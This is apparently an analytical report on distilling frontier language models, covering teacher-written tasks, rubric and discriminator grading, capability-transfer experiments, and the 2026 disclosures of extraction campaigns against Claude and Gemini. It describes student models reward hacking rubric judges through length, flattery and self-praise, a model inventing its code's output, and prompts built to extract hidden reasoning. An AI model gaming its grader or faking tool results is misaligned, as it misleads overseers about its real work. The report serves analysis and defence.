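Many wrong answer keys do little damage, since if the student never gives the key's answer, all its attempts fail and provide no training signal. A wrong key does harm when it matches a mistake the student sometimes makes, so that training rewards the mistake. Filtering by difficulty makes this worse because it removes tasks the student always fails, including those with absurd keys, but keeps those with plausible wrong keys.

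*UI-Mate* (2026), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires each task's verifier to give 0 in the starting state and 1 in the state the reference solution reaches. This basic check catches a test that passes before the student has done anything. It misses one that checks only that a file exists when the instructions ask for a correct report, so a later stage tests whether the verifier matches the instructions. DeepSeek has several agents attempt each new task and another inspect their work for ways to cheat. It also removes anything in the environment that would reveal the solution. A copier who skips such checks makes fewer requests, but the student may learn to pass tests without doing the work.

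### The teacher as judge

Where no program can tell whether an answer is good, as with medical advice or an essay, a judge model can apply a rubric. In the setup in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge reads an attempt once and gives each criterion $k$ a mark $s_k$ of 0 or 1. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

For a question about a child's fever, the rubric might give a weight of 5 to a safe dose, 3 to the warning signs that call for a doctor, and 1 to plain language. An answer that leaves out only the warning signs earns 6/9, or 0.67. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, compared rubric scoring with asking the judge for a single overall rating. In relative terms, the best rubric method did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a medical test, and 7% better on GPQA Diamond, a science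 test.

They also found that rubrics help smaller judges match the preferred judgements more closely. A copier may therefore not need the teacher to do the grading, because it can ask the teacher for one rubric per task and have a weaker model apply it. For a finance project, Lu and colleagues produced about 14,000 problems from 340 questions written by experts, and used an open model on their own machines to compare each final answer with the key. A strong judge matters most when the work is hard to check, as in CNAS's example of translating an entire codebase.

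A copier can also show the teacher two answers and ask which is better. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, describe copiers collecting such rankings as data for reinforcement learning. The usual way to use them is to train a reward model $R$, which gives each answer a score such that the probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}}.$$

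Once trained, the reward model can score any number of attempts without the teacher. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions with 64 attempts at each, so a reward model that DeepSeek trained scored about 9.2 million attempts in one pass. However, the reward model is a copy of the judge and becomes less reliable as the student's answers differ more from those it was trained on.

The Frontier Model Forum lists a method in which the copier asks the model to explain how it evaluates an answer, including its criteria and how it weighs them. The student model can then learn from the explanation as it would from any other reasoning trace. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude as a reward model for rubric-based grading.

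The main danger in grading is reward hacking, in which the student learns to raise the judge's score without doing the task better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models that score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Training raises the total, so if exploiting a bias is easier than improving the answer, the score rises while quality stays the same or falls. Known biases favor long answers, flattery, and answers that assert their own correctness. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier researchers saw models add wordy evaluations of their own work that misled the grader.

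GRPO can also magnify small errors in the grades. Because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, only their relative spacing matters. If seven attempts score 0.80 and the eighth scores 0.82, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. When the attempts are about equally good, the student may be learning mostly from noise in the judge's grades.

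To detect hacking, *Rubric Dropout* has a stronger judge from another model family grade the student every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, that indicates hacking, because a training judge that is always too generous would only shift its own scores by a constant. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), several models grade each attempt during training, and their disagreement becomes part of the reward. Both methods make the grades more trustworthy but require more requests.

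### The teacher as the reference for a discriminator

The Forum's version of prompt generation avoids most of these requests, because the teacher answers each prompt only once. The discriminator gives each answer a score, and training teaches it to score the teacher's answer above the student's. The student, in turn, learns to raise its own score. With $y_T$ for the teacher's answer to a prompt $x$, $y_S$ for the student's, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the objective is

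$$\max_{S} \min_{D} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\big(D(x, y_T) - D(x, y_S)\big)\right].$$

The discriminator $D$ is trained to minimize this quantity and the student $S$ to maximize it. If the discriminator gives both answers the same score, the quantity is $\log 2$, the same as for a coin toss. Researchers call this training adversarial because the two models have opposing objectives. The term doesn't indicate whether the teacher's owner gave permission.

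This lets a student learn from its own writing without access to the teacher's probabilities. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, show that, apart from a constant for each prompt, an ideal discriminator's score is

$$\log \frac{P_T(y \mid x)}{P_S(y \mid x)},$$

where $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to the answer $y$. The score is high for answers the teacher would write more often than the student does. Averaged over the student's own answers, it equals minus the KL divergence from student to teacher, again apart from the constant. The discriminator therefore estimates from text alone a quantity that the API does not reveal. A real discriminator only approximates it.

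*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) tested the method with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. The researchers took 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and obtained one GPT-5-Chat answer to each. The students were five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Each student first trained with ordinary SFT for one pass through the data, while the discriminator learned to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. In two further passes, the student wrote eight answers to every prompt, the discriminator scored them, and GRPO updated the student, while the discriminator kept learning. The whole procedure took about 30 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips for the largest student.

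GPT-4o then rated answers to 500 held-out prompts from the same collection and to prompts from Dolly, a separate set of instructions. The results for the 14-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-14B, are below, with the average answer length in tokens.

| Model | Chat score | Chat length | Dolly score | Dolly length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat (teacher) | 51.7 | 329 | 49.8 | 149 |
| Student before training | 50.0 | 322 | 49.1 | 202 |
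| Student after SFT only | 50.6 | 319 | 48.2 | 151 |
| Student after discriminator training | 52.1 | 439 | 50.4 | 263 |

With the discriminator, the student scored slightly above its teacher on both sets, while SFT alone lowered the student's Dolly score. Discriminator training also beat SFT on every test set for the other students. On the chat prompts, the score of the smallest Qwen student, with 3 billion weights, rose from 45.8 to 48.9, close to the 49.2 that a 7-billion-weight model reached through SFT.

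This test barely separates GPT-5-Chat from the 14-billion-weight student, which was only 1.7 points behind before training, so the trained student's matching score is less impressive than it seems. Training also made the student's chat answers 36% longer, and GPT-4o was told to rate level of detail, among other qualities. Human raters agreed with the ranking, preferring the discriminator-trained student more than half the time in almost every comparison. But Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that raters are easily impressed by style, and Ye and colleagues say their own method captures the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics". The experiment is good evidence that a discriminator can transfer a way of answering, but weak evidence that it can transfer hard skills such as maths or programming, which Ye and colleagues did not test.

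The discriminator has to be updated as the student trains. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Using a stronger discriminator, with 7 billion weights instead of 3 billion, did not help and lowered the smallest student's chat score from 48.9 to 47.8. Ma and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found that a discriminator given only the student's latest answers can stop detecting faults that have disappeared from those answers but may return. Mixing in earlier answers improved results by one to two percentage points.

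Ma and colleagues sent no requests to the teacher during training because they reused 192,014 GPT-5 Chat answers released with the earlier project. The owner of such a collection can train many students against it without sending the provider any further requests that it could detect.

### How many requests each use takes

In a training run with 50,000 tasks, eight attempts at each task per pass and three passes through the set, the student makes 1.2 million attempts.

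| What the copier asks the teacher to do | Requests |
|---|---|
| Write each task, with its answer key or tests | 50,000 |
| Answer each prompt once, for a discriminator | 50,000 |
| Grade every attempt | 1,200,000 |
| Compare every pair of attempts in each group | 4,200,000 |

The first figure assumes one request per task and no waste. If 43% of tasks are usable, as in the better method of Lu and colleagues, the copier needs about 117,000 candidates, and that method takes several requests for each. At five requests per candidate, the total would be about 580,000, roughly half the number needed for grading. The total stays near 50,000 for simple tasks and gets closer to the grading total for complicated ones.

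A provider that monitors only volume would notice the grading but probably miss the task writing. The 50,000 task-writing requests, spread over 30 days, come to about 1,700 a day, or just over one a minute, which a modest business application could send. A limit low enough to stop them would also stop many ordinary customers. Yet the copier can use each task for 24 attempts in this run alone, while each grade applies to only one attempt.

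A provider cannot reliably distinguish task writing from grading by how much a customer spends. Writing 50,000 agent tasks at $1.08 each costs $54,000. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long and the provider charges an assumed $5 per million input tokens, 1.2 million grades cost about $60,000. The bills are similar, although grading takes 24 times as many requests.

The more important difference between tasks and grades is when the copier needs them. A copier can collect tasks months before training, including the harder ones the student will need as it improves. Grades have to arrive during training because each update depends on them. If the provider's model is the grader, closing the copier's accounts mid-run stops training until the copier finds another judge. Training can continue if the copier used the model only to write tasks and already has them all.

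## How much capability is transferred

Published tests of distillation usually score the student as soon as fine-tuning ends. A company building a competitive model would then use reinforcement learning (RL), which might multiply the gains from distillation or might have produced the same ability without a teacher. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small models with distillation alone, RL alone, and both. They did this mainly to test whether defences against copying survive later RL, but their comparison also measures how much distillation helps a developer who can run RL.

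### Distillation, reinforcement learning and both together

The researchers, most of them at Oxford, started from eight open base models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. For distillation, they trained each model once on a set of maths questions, each paired with one solution from a 14-billion-weight Qwen model that had already gone through RL. The smallest model had a 1.5-billion-weight teacher instead. For RL, they trained the same base models on the same questions with GRPO. They also put five of the models through distillation and then RL. None of these five had more than 3 billion weights, because the team lacked the computing power to do this with larger ones.

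The scores below are percentages averaged over three tests. GSM8K consists of school word problems, while Minerva Math and MATH500 draw on the same collection of competition problems.

| Student | Before training | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
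| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | not run |

RL alone beat distillation alone for seven of the eight students. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tended to write Python code to solve a problem and then make up the code's output. This often gave the right answer, so RL reinforced it. The teacher's solutions contained no code, and distillation removed the behavior.

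All five students trained with both distillation and RL got their best average that way, but the gain from distilling first varied a lot. Distillation alone raised Qwen2.5-1.5B by 26.6 points over the untrained model. RL alone raised it by 30.1 points, and distilling before RL added only half a point to that. For this student, a test that stopped after fine-tuning would have overstated the value of copying to a developer with a working RL pipeline by a factor of about fifty. For Gemma, the same test would have understated it, because distillation added 2.9 points on its own but 6.8 points when RL followed.

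A half-point difference is also too small to trust, because MATH500 has only 500 questions and chance alone can move a score by about two points. The evidence that distillation helps a student that also gets RL therefore comes mostly from Llama and Gemma, which gained 6.2 and 6.8 points. The Qwen models may have gained less because they had already learned much of this mathematics in pre-training and had less to learn from a teacher.

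DeepSeek's paper on R1 reports the opposite ranking for a larger student. On the AIME 2024 maths test, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 47.0% after RL alone and 72.6% after distillation from R1. The two results are compatible because the teachers were so different. R1 was far stronger than the student could become through RL alone, while the teacher in the Oxford experiment was a modest open model trained with the same kind of RL. A company copying a leading commercial model is closer to DeepSeek's case, so the Oxford figures probably understate what a strong teacher adds.

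### Solving more problems and solving them reliably

Accuracy on a single attempt does not explain why the combination works best. Researchers look instead at pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem are correct, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all the problems. With $k = 1$ this is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$ it approaches the share of problems the model can solve at all. Javaheri and colleagues sampled 256 answers to every question and calculated pass@k for values of $k$ up to 128.

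Suppose one student solves six out of ten problems, each 90% of the time, and never solves the other four, while a second student solves nine of the ten, each 40% of the time. The first has the better pass@1, 54% against 36%. With 128 attempts at each problem, the second does better, 90% against 60%.

In the experiment, RL tended to raise pass@1 more than distillation did, while distillation tended to raise pass@k more at high $k$. Distillation followed by RL gave the best pass@1 and sometimes a higher pass@k.

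The difference follows from what each method penalises. Distillation minimises the KL divergence from teacher to student, which becomes large wherever the teacher often writes something that the student almost never would. Imagine a teacher that uses two correct methods equally often. One student gives each method a probability of 45% and makes mistakes the remaining 10% of the time, for a divergence of

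$$\log \frac{0.5}{0.45} \approx 0.11.$$

Another student never makes a mistake but uses the first method 99% of the time and the second 1%:

$$0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61.$$

The first student scores better under distillation, although it is wrong one time in ten. The second scores better under RL, which rewards correct answers whatever the method. Distillation therefore spreads a student's probability over many approaches, including some it carries out badly, while RL concentrates it on the approaches that already work.

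That concentration has a drawback, because RL can only reinforce successes that occur. If distillation raises a student's pass rate on a problem from one in a thousand to one in twenty, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from under 1% to 34%, and RL can start to make the solution reliable. Copied answers are therefore most valuable on problems just beyond the student's ability, and they can help even if they don't make the student accurate on their own.

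A high pass@k can overstate a model's understanding, since in 128 attempts the model may sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning. This could make a distilled student seem more capable than it is, because its answers vary more.

### Larger students and broader skills

The Oxford tests covered only mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and the answers were at most 2,048 tokens long. A company copying a model would more likely want skills such as writing software over many hours, and its student model would be hundreds of times larger. Javaheri and colleagues point out that developers of much larger models also distil first and then apply RL, often in several rounds. This supports training in that order but doesn't show how many points the copied data would add.

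Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the limited evidence on larger students. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared R1 with the Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
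| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student kept 87% of its teacher's score on GPQA's doctoral-level science questions and 97% on MATH, an easier set of competition problems. The smallest kept less than half on GPQA but 86% on MATH.

Epoch then estimated that, without distillation, a model would need several times as much pre-training to reach the same scores on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. Epoch finds the gap between these estimates suspicious, and rightly so, because a saving that varies this much between tests cannot measure general capability. DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on text, not on R1's full probabilities as Epoch says, so the results are more relevant to copying through an API.

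Savings were smaller in broader comparisons. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tests that depend on recalling facts. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can save a developer several times the computing power across a broad range of skills, and far more for a single narrow one.

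In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap but does not close it.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, in its own research, distillation could bring significant gains in coding, tool use and logical reasoning with fewer exchanges than copiers had collected in the campaigns it described. A distilled model also became more useful for dangerous work in biology or hacking, although the exchanges contained little about either subject. If that is right, a general improvement in reasoning carries over into fields the copier asked little about.

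The statement gives no scores or sample sizes, and "fewer" is an easy claim to meet, since the campaigns ranged from 400,000 to 151 million exchanges. Anthropic's earlier risk report gives a more specific threshold. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the blog rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the copier gets roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the student really improves at agentic coding, hacking or biology. The company tests for improvement by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from its own service. But the summary mentions no RL after the fine-tuning, and the Qwen2.5-1.5B example shows that such a test can greatly overstate the benefit to a company that would have used RL anyway.

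### What the exchange counts imply

Much of the public argument about copying is based on the volume of text copied. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, estimates that volume at 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The two companies account for nearly all of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February. Olmo 3, which Lambert helped build, had a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, and he thought that expanding such a set tenfold would be reasonable, so the copied text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

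CNAS added DeepSeek and applied this estimate to three companies. Epoch AI had put R1's whole fine-tuning set at 6.4 billion tokens, and CNAS argued that even a third of the total would exceed it "by orders of magnitude". A third of the total is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's set, which is about one order of magnitude. The companies' shares were also very unequal. The next table applies Lambert's assumption to each company separately and adds two of the larger counts that Anthropic published in September.

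| Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Number | Implied tokens | Multiple of R1's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, disclosed in February | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot, disclosed in February | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5–13 |
| MiniMax, disclosed in February | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 20–51 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion | 19–47 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 236–590 |

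DeepSeek's February total of 150,000 exchanges is smaller than R1's data set, even using the lower figure of 4.3 billion tokens that follows from DeepSeek's own description of its data. Lambert called the effect of those exchanges on DeepSeek's next model negligible and guessed that a small team had been running an experiment. That was a fair reading in February, but the July figure is eighty times larger and covers only two weeks, so it is no longer plausible that DeepSeek took too little text to matter.

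The high figures deserve as much suspicion as the low ones. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* notes that R1's base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed, Alibaba would have collected between a tenth and a quarter of that amount from Claude in three months. The average exchange was probably much shorter. When a model works as an agent, a single task can take dozens of requests. Each request repeats the conversation so far, and each reply may add only a few hundred tokens. Some of DeepSeek's July traffic also consisted of its own customers' requests, which it had passed on to Claude.

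Token counts also don't reflect the purpose of the exchanges. Part of DeepSeek's February traffic was rubric grading, and it makes little sense to count a grade as 10,000 tokens of training data. A small total can still have a large effect. The s1 project brought out strong mathematical reasoning with a thousand examples, and 150,000 exchanges are fifteen times the number at which Anthropic begins to consider an attack successful. The volumes do show that several companies had enough material for a serious fine-tuning set, provided that the material was good.

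### How much copying explains rivals' progress

The US government has taken the strongest position. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the advisory behind the September warning, calls distillation the core of six companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They add that DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of the data the company took from American models.

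CNAS argues on economic grounds that these capable, well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making a major strategic error if they did not benefit from copying. It also cites a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that the practice was widespread. China has few firms that sell the kind of expert-written data and RL environments American developers buy, so Chinese developers may be getting them from American models instead.

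This is good evidence that copying is useful, but it cannot show that copying is the main source of a model's capability. Copied answers cost so little compared with a large training run that a company would buy them for even a very small improvement. Lambert suggests that Chinese companies also copy because they are limited more by chips than by money, and a rival's API lets them use someone else's chips to produce synthetic data. If so, they might have produced much of the data themselves with enough computing power of their own.

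The advisory's list of distilled models is also hard to reconcile with release dates. It includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of the three existed. The agencies may mean the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later that year. If so, the list is not evidence of how the original R1, which caused the alarm, gained its abilities.

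DeepSeek's researchers told the referees who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). They acknowledged that the base model had trained on web pages that included AI-generated text. In a passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek adds that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI models, so the base model may have gained knowledge from those models indirectly, but that the company did not include such text on purpose.

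The denial covers only OpenAI's reasoning examples in one model, not other providers or what DeepSeek did afterwards. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* criticises DeepSeek for not publishing its training data. Researchers elsewhere have used DeepSeek's method, GRPO, successfully, and in the Oxford experiment it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 16% to 65% without any teacher. A company with that method and enough chips could plausibly have built a strong reasoning model without copying one, although this does not prove that DeepSeek did.

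Sceptics' main argument concerns RL. Lambert argues that RL now contributes a large part of a leading model's quality, and that most of the compute it uses goes to generating attempts. The student has to generate these attempts itself, so an API cannot supply them. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, he describes copied answers as a way to start fine-tuning in a field that is new to the developer, such as research-level physics, and says that much work remains afterwards. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and open projects that switched to stronger teachers have struggled to train better students. He expects distillation to matter less as RL grows.

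The argument is persuasive for answers but weaker for tasks. Lambert himself says that prompts are often the hardest part of the data to obtain, especially those with carefully designed RL environments, and a teacher model can write both the prompts and the environments. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its RL environments. More RL could therefore mean that a developer copying a model needs fewer worked solutions from it but more problems.

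The agencies state that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, to train Kimi K3. Lambert disagrees, and thinks the timing makes it likely that Fable 5 had no influence on K3. Anthropic's report, which covers activity up to August, lists only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, in which Zhipu targeted Fable. This supports Lambert's view, but settling the question would require Moonshot's training records.

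Benchmark trends are weak evidence of how much capability is transferred. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, tracks the best American and Chinese models on an index that Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. By SCSP's approximate reading, the American lead shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024 at the latest, so most of the catching up came before the period they describe, and the lead widened during it. That would be odd if copying were the main cause, but copying may have started earlier, and the lead might have widened further without it. SCSP itself warns that convergence does not establish causation.

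Chinese models' relative strengths on different tests don't show how much capability was transferred, either. CNAS observes that these models come closest to American ones in software engineering and science and lag on abstract puzzles. This could be because software engineering and science skills are easier to copy, or because Chinese companies chose to work on the skills that sell.

The effect of stopping the copying is also disputed. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large technology groups with plenty of their own data. But by Anthropic's count, Alibaba, one of the largest of these groups, ran the largest campaign. Either Alibaba's own data could not replace Claude's answers, or the answers were cheap enough to be worth taking anyway.

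### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would train one base model with and without the copied data. Because of what the Oxford comparison found, both versions would have to go through the developer's full RL before being scored. The scoring would have to cover long software tasks as well as mathematics, and each version would need several runs, since differences of a point or two can arise by chance.

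The hardest choice is what to give the second version in place of the copied data. If it gets nothing, the experiment measures the value of having a teacher at all. If it gets the same amount of text from the developer's own previous model, or from a strong open model, the experiment measures what the rival's model in particular contributed. The second comparison is the one that matters to a provider deciding how much to inconvenience honest customers, because a copier it shuts out will turn to the next best teacher.

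Outsiders cannot run either version. According to CNAS, they lack the developer's baseline model, its private training data, and the copied exchanges, which are scattered among several American companies. DeepSeek published the base model behind R1, so they lack only the data for R1. A full-scale test would also require training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and its result might not hold for long. For example, the value of a grade on a problem that takes 10,000 tokens to solve is a poor guide to its value on one that takes ten million.

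The copiers could measure how much capability the exchanges transfer, and probably already know roughly, since developers routinely test which data improves their models. A provider could do part of this measurement. Anthropic has the exchanges it served and can fine-tune open base models on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of them, apply the same RL to each, and compare the results with RL alone. Publishing the results would reveal little to copiers, who can already measure the same thing, and would give everyone else the first real estimate of how much capability an exchange transfers.

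## What the campaigns disclosed in 2026 asked for

Only the provider has a full record of what a copier asked its model to do. In 2026, three American providers described parts of their records. On 12 February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign against Google's model Gemini, and OpenAI sent a US House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek. On 23 February, Anthropic published counts for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory. Anthropic's report of 10 September named the same three companies again, along with Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

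The table groups the campaigns by their main use of the model. The model was Claude in every case except the one Google reported. The figures are minimums or close to it.

| Main use | Company | Period | Exchanges | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and reasoning | Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | Reasoning on software and long agent tasks |
| Answers and reasoning | Moonshot | Disclosed in February | 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
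| Answers and reasoning | Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | Reasoning traces, and replies for its own customers |
| Answers and reasoning | MiniMax | Disclosed in February | 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Answers and reasoning | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | Reasoning traces, and replies for its own customers |
| Answers and reasoning | Not named (Gemini) | Disclosed in February | 100,000 | Reasoning in languages other than English |
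| Grading | DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | 150,000 | Rubric grades, reasoning, politically safe text |
| Tasks, tests, scoring and cleaning | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | Mostly cleaning of reasoning it had already collected |
| Rebuilt coding sessions | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | Rewritten sessions and environments for SFT and RL |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them, but the counts cover periods of different lengths. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day and DeepSeek about 860,000, so DeepSeek's daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's, although its total was only a twelfth as large. Moonshot averaged 250,000 a day, Zhipu 200,000 and Xiaomi 20,000.

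### Answers and reasoning

Alibaba had Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 write out their reasoning before each answer, saved the text and converted it into supervised fine-tuning examples. According to Anthropic, these examples helped train three successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Most of the requests concerned software engineering and long tasks for agents, and they peaked at nearly 3 million a day.

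Like many programmers, Alibaba's staff also used Claude to help build their own systems. It worked on their training infrastructure, RL environments and model architecture research. This isn't distillation in the strict sense, because none of the output has to become training text, but it could still improve the next Qwen model.

The campaigns sought capabilities that a company selling a general chatbot needs. According to the February disclosure, MiniMax concentrated on coding and on getting a model to coordinate tools, while Moonshot wanted more variety, including computer vision and agents that operate a computer. The NSA, CISA and FBI listed a still broader range of subjects. They said DeepSeek also collected material on legal work, creative writing and coaching, and Alibaba wanted customer-service dialogue.

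DeepSeek also had Claude write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. This request had little to do with capability. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

The campaign against Gemini was small by comparison, with just over 100,000 prompts. They covered many kinds of tasks and were written to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in the user's own language. Google Threat Intelligence Group inferred from the range of tasks that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the campaign while it was running and protected the internal reasoning. If the campaign had succeeded, it would have yielded about a hundred times as many examples as the s1 set. Google attributes such attempts to private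 companies and researchers around the world but doesn't name any.

Most of the September cases also involved hidden reasoning, and some of the companies obtained it. One of these companies ran a trial of more than 12,000 requests, most of which failed, before starting its main campaign. A trial of that size is visible, which gives defenders a chance to respond before most of the loss occurs.

OpenAI's memo has the least detail. A Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting results from American models to train the next version of R1, and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round its defences. The coverage doesn't say how many exchanges were involved.

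### Grades, tasks and cleaned data

DeepSeek's rubric grading is the clearest case of a company using Claude as a judge. Anthropic did not say how many of the 150,000 exchanges were grades. Even if all of them were, they would cover eight attempts at each of fewer than 19,000 tasks. That is too few for a large training run that sends every attempt to Claude, but enough for an experiment or for training a reward model.

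OpenAI may have seen something similar. Seetharaman and Arámburo, who covered the memo for Reuters, describe distillation as having an established model evaluate a newer model's answers. Most accounts describe it as collecting the established model's own answers, so their definition may be loose or may reflect what the memo alleged.

Zhipu used Claude at more stages of training than any other company in the table, from writing tasks to judging outputs, but most of its requests were for cleaning. Over ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in which Zhipu sent captured reasoning back to Claude to clean up for training, about a quarter of Zhipu's traffic in that period.

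Later, before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu split one job between models from two American companies. Its researchers used public data on software vulnerabilities to write capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles where finding a hidden string proves success. They collected solutions from the other company's leading model and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Each company saw only its part of the work, so neither could have reconstructed the whole process from its own traffic without recognising the sender.

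Zhipu had first tried to use Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, for this work, but gave up because Fable's safeguards against hacking degraded the results. Anthropic built those safeguards to prevent misuse, and here they also protected the capability from being copied. They would not protect ordinary coding or mathematics, which a provider has no safety reason to restrict.

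Xiaomi's requests were fewer but more elaborate. It sent Claude conversations and coding sessions that its customers had already had with its MiMo models. Claude reconstructed the developer's working environment from the record of a session, turned long, untidy conversations into cleaner ones, wrote both sides of invented exchanges between a developer and a model, and judged the quality of some answers. Xiaomi could then train a student model with SFT on the rewritten conversations and with RL in the reconstructed environments.

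The number of requests, 400,000, is a poor measure of the value of Xiaomi's campaign, because a student model can train in the same rebuilt environment repeatedly. If one request in a hundred produced a working environment, Xiaomi would have 4,000 of them, more than twice as many as DeepSeek built for the general agent tasks in V3.2. Anthropic does not say how many environments Xiaomi obtained or how well they worked.

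### Prompts from real customers

Xiaomi's prompts came from people trying to get their own work done. So did some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's, but these two companies passed customers' requests to Claude as they arrived and showed the customers Claude's replies. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using its model Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training. DeepSeek selected customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, so a high proportion of the requests it relayed would have been programming work.

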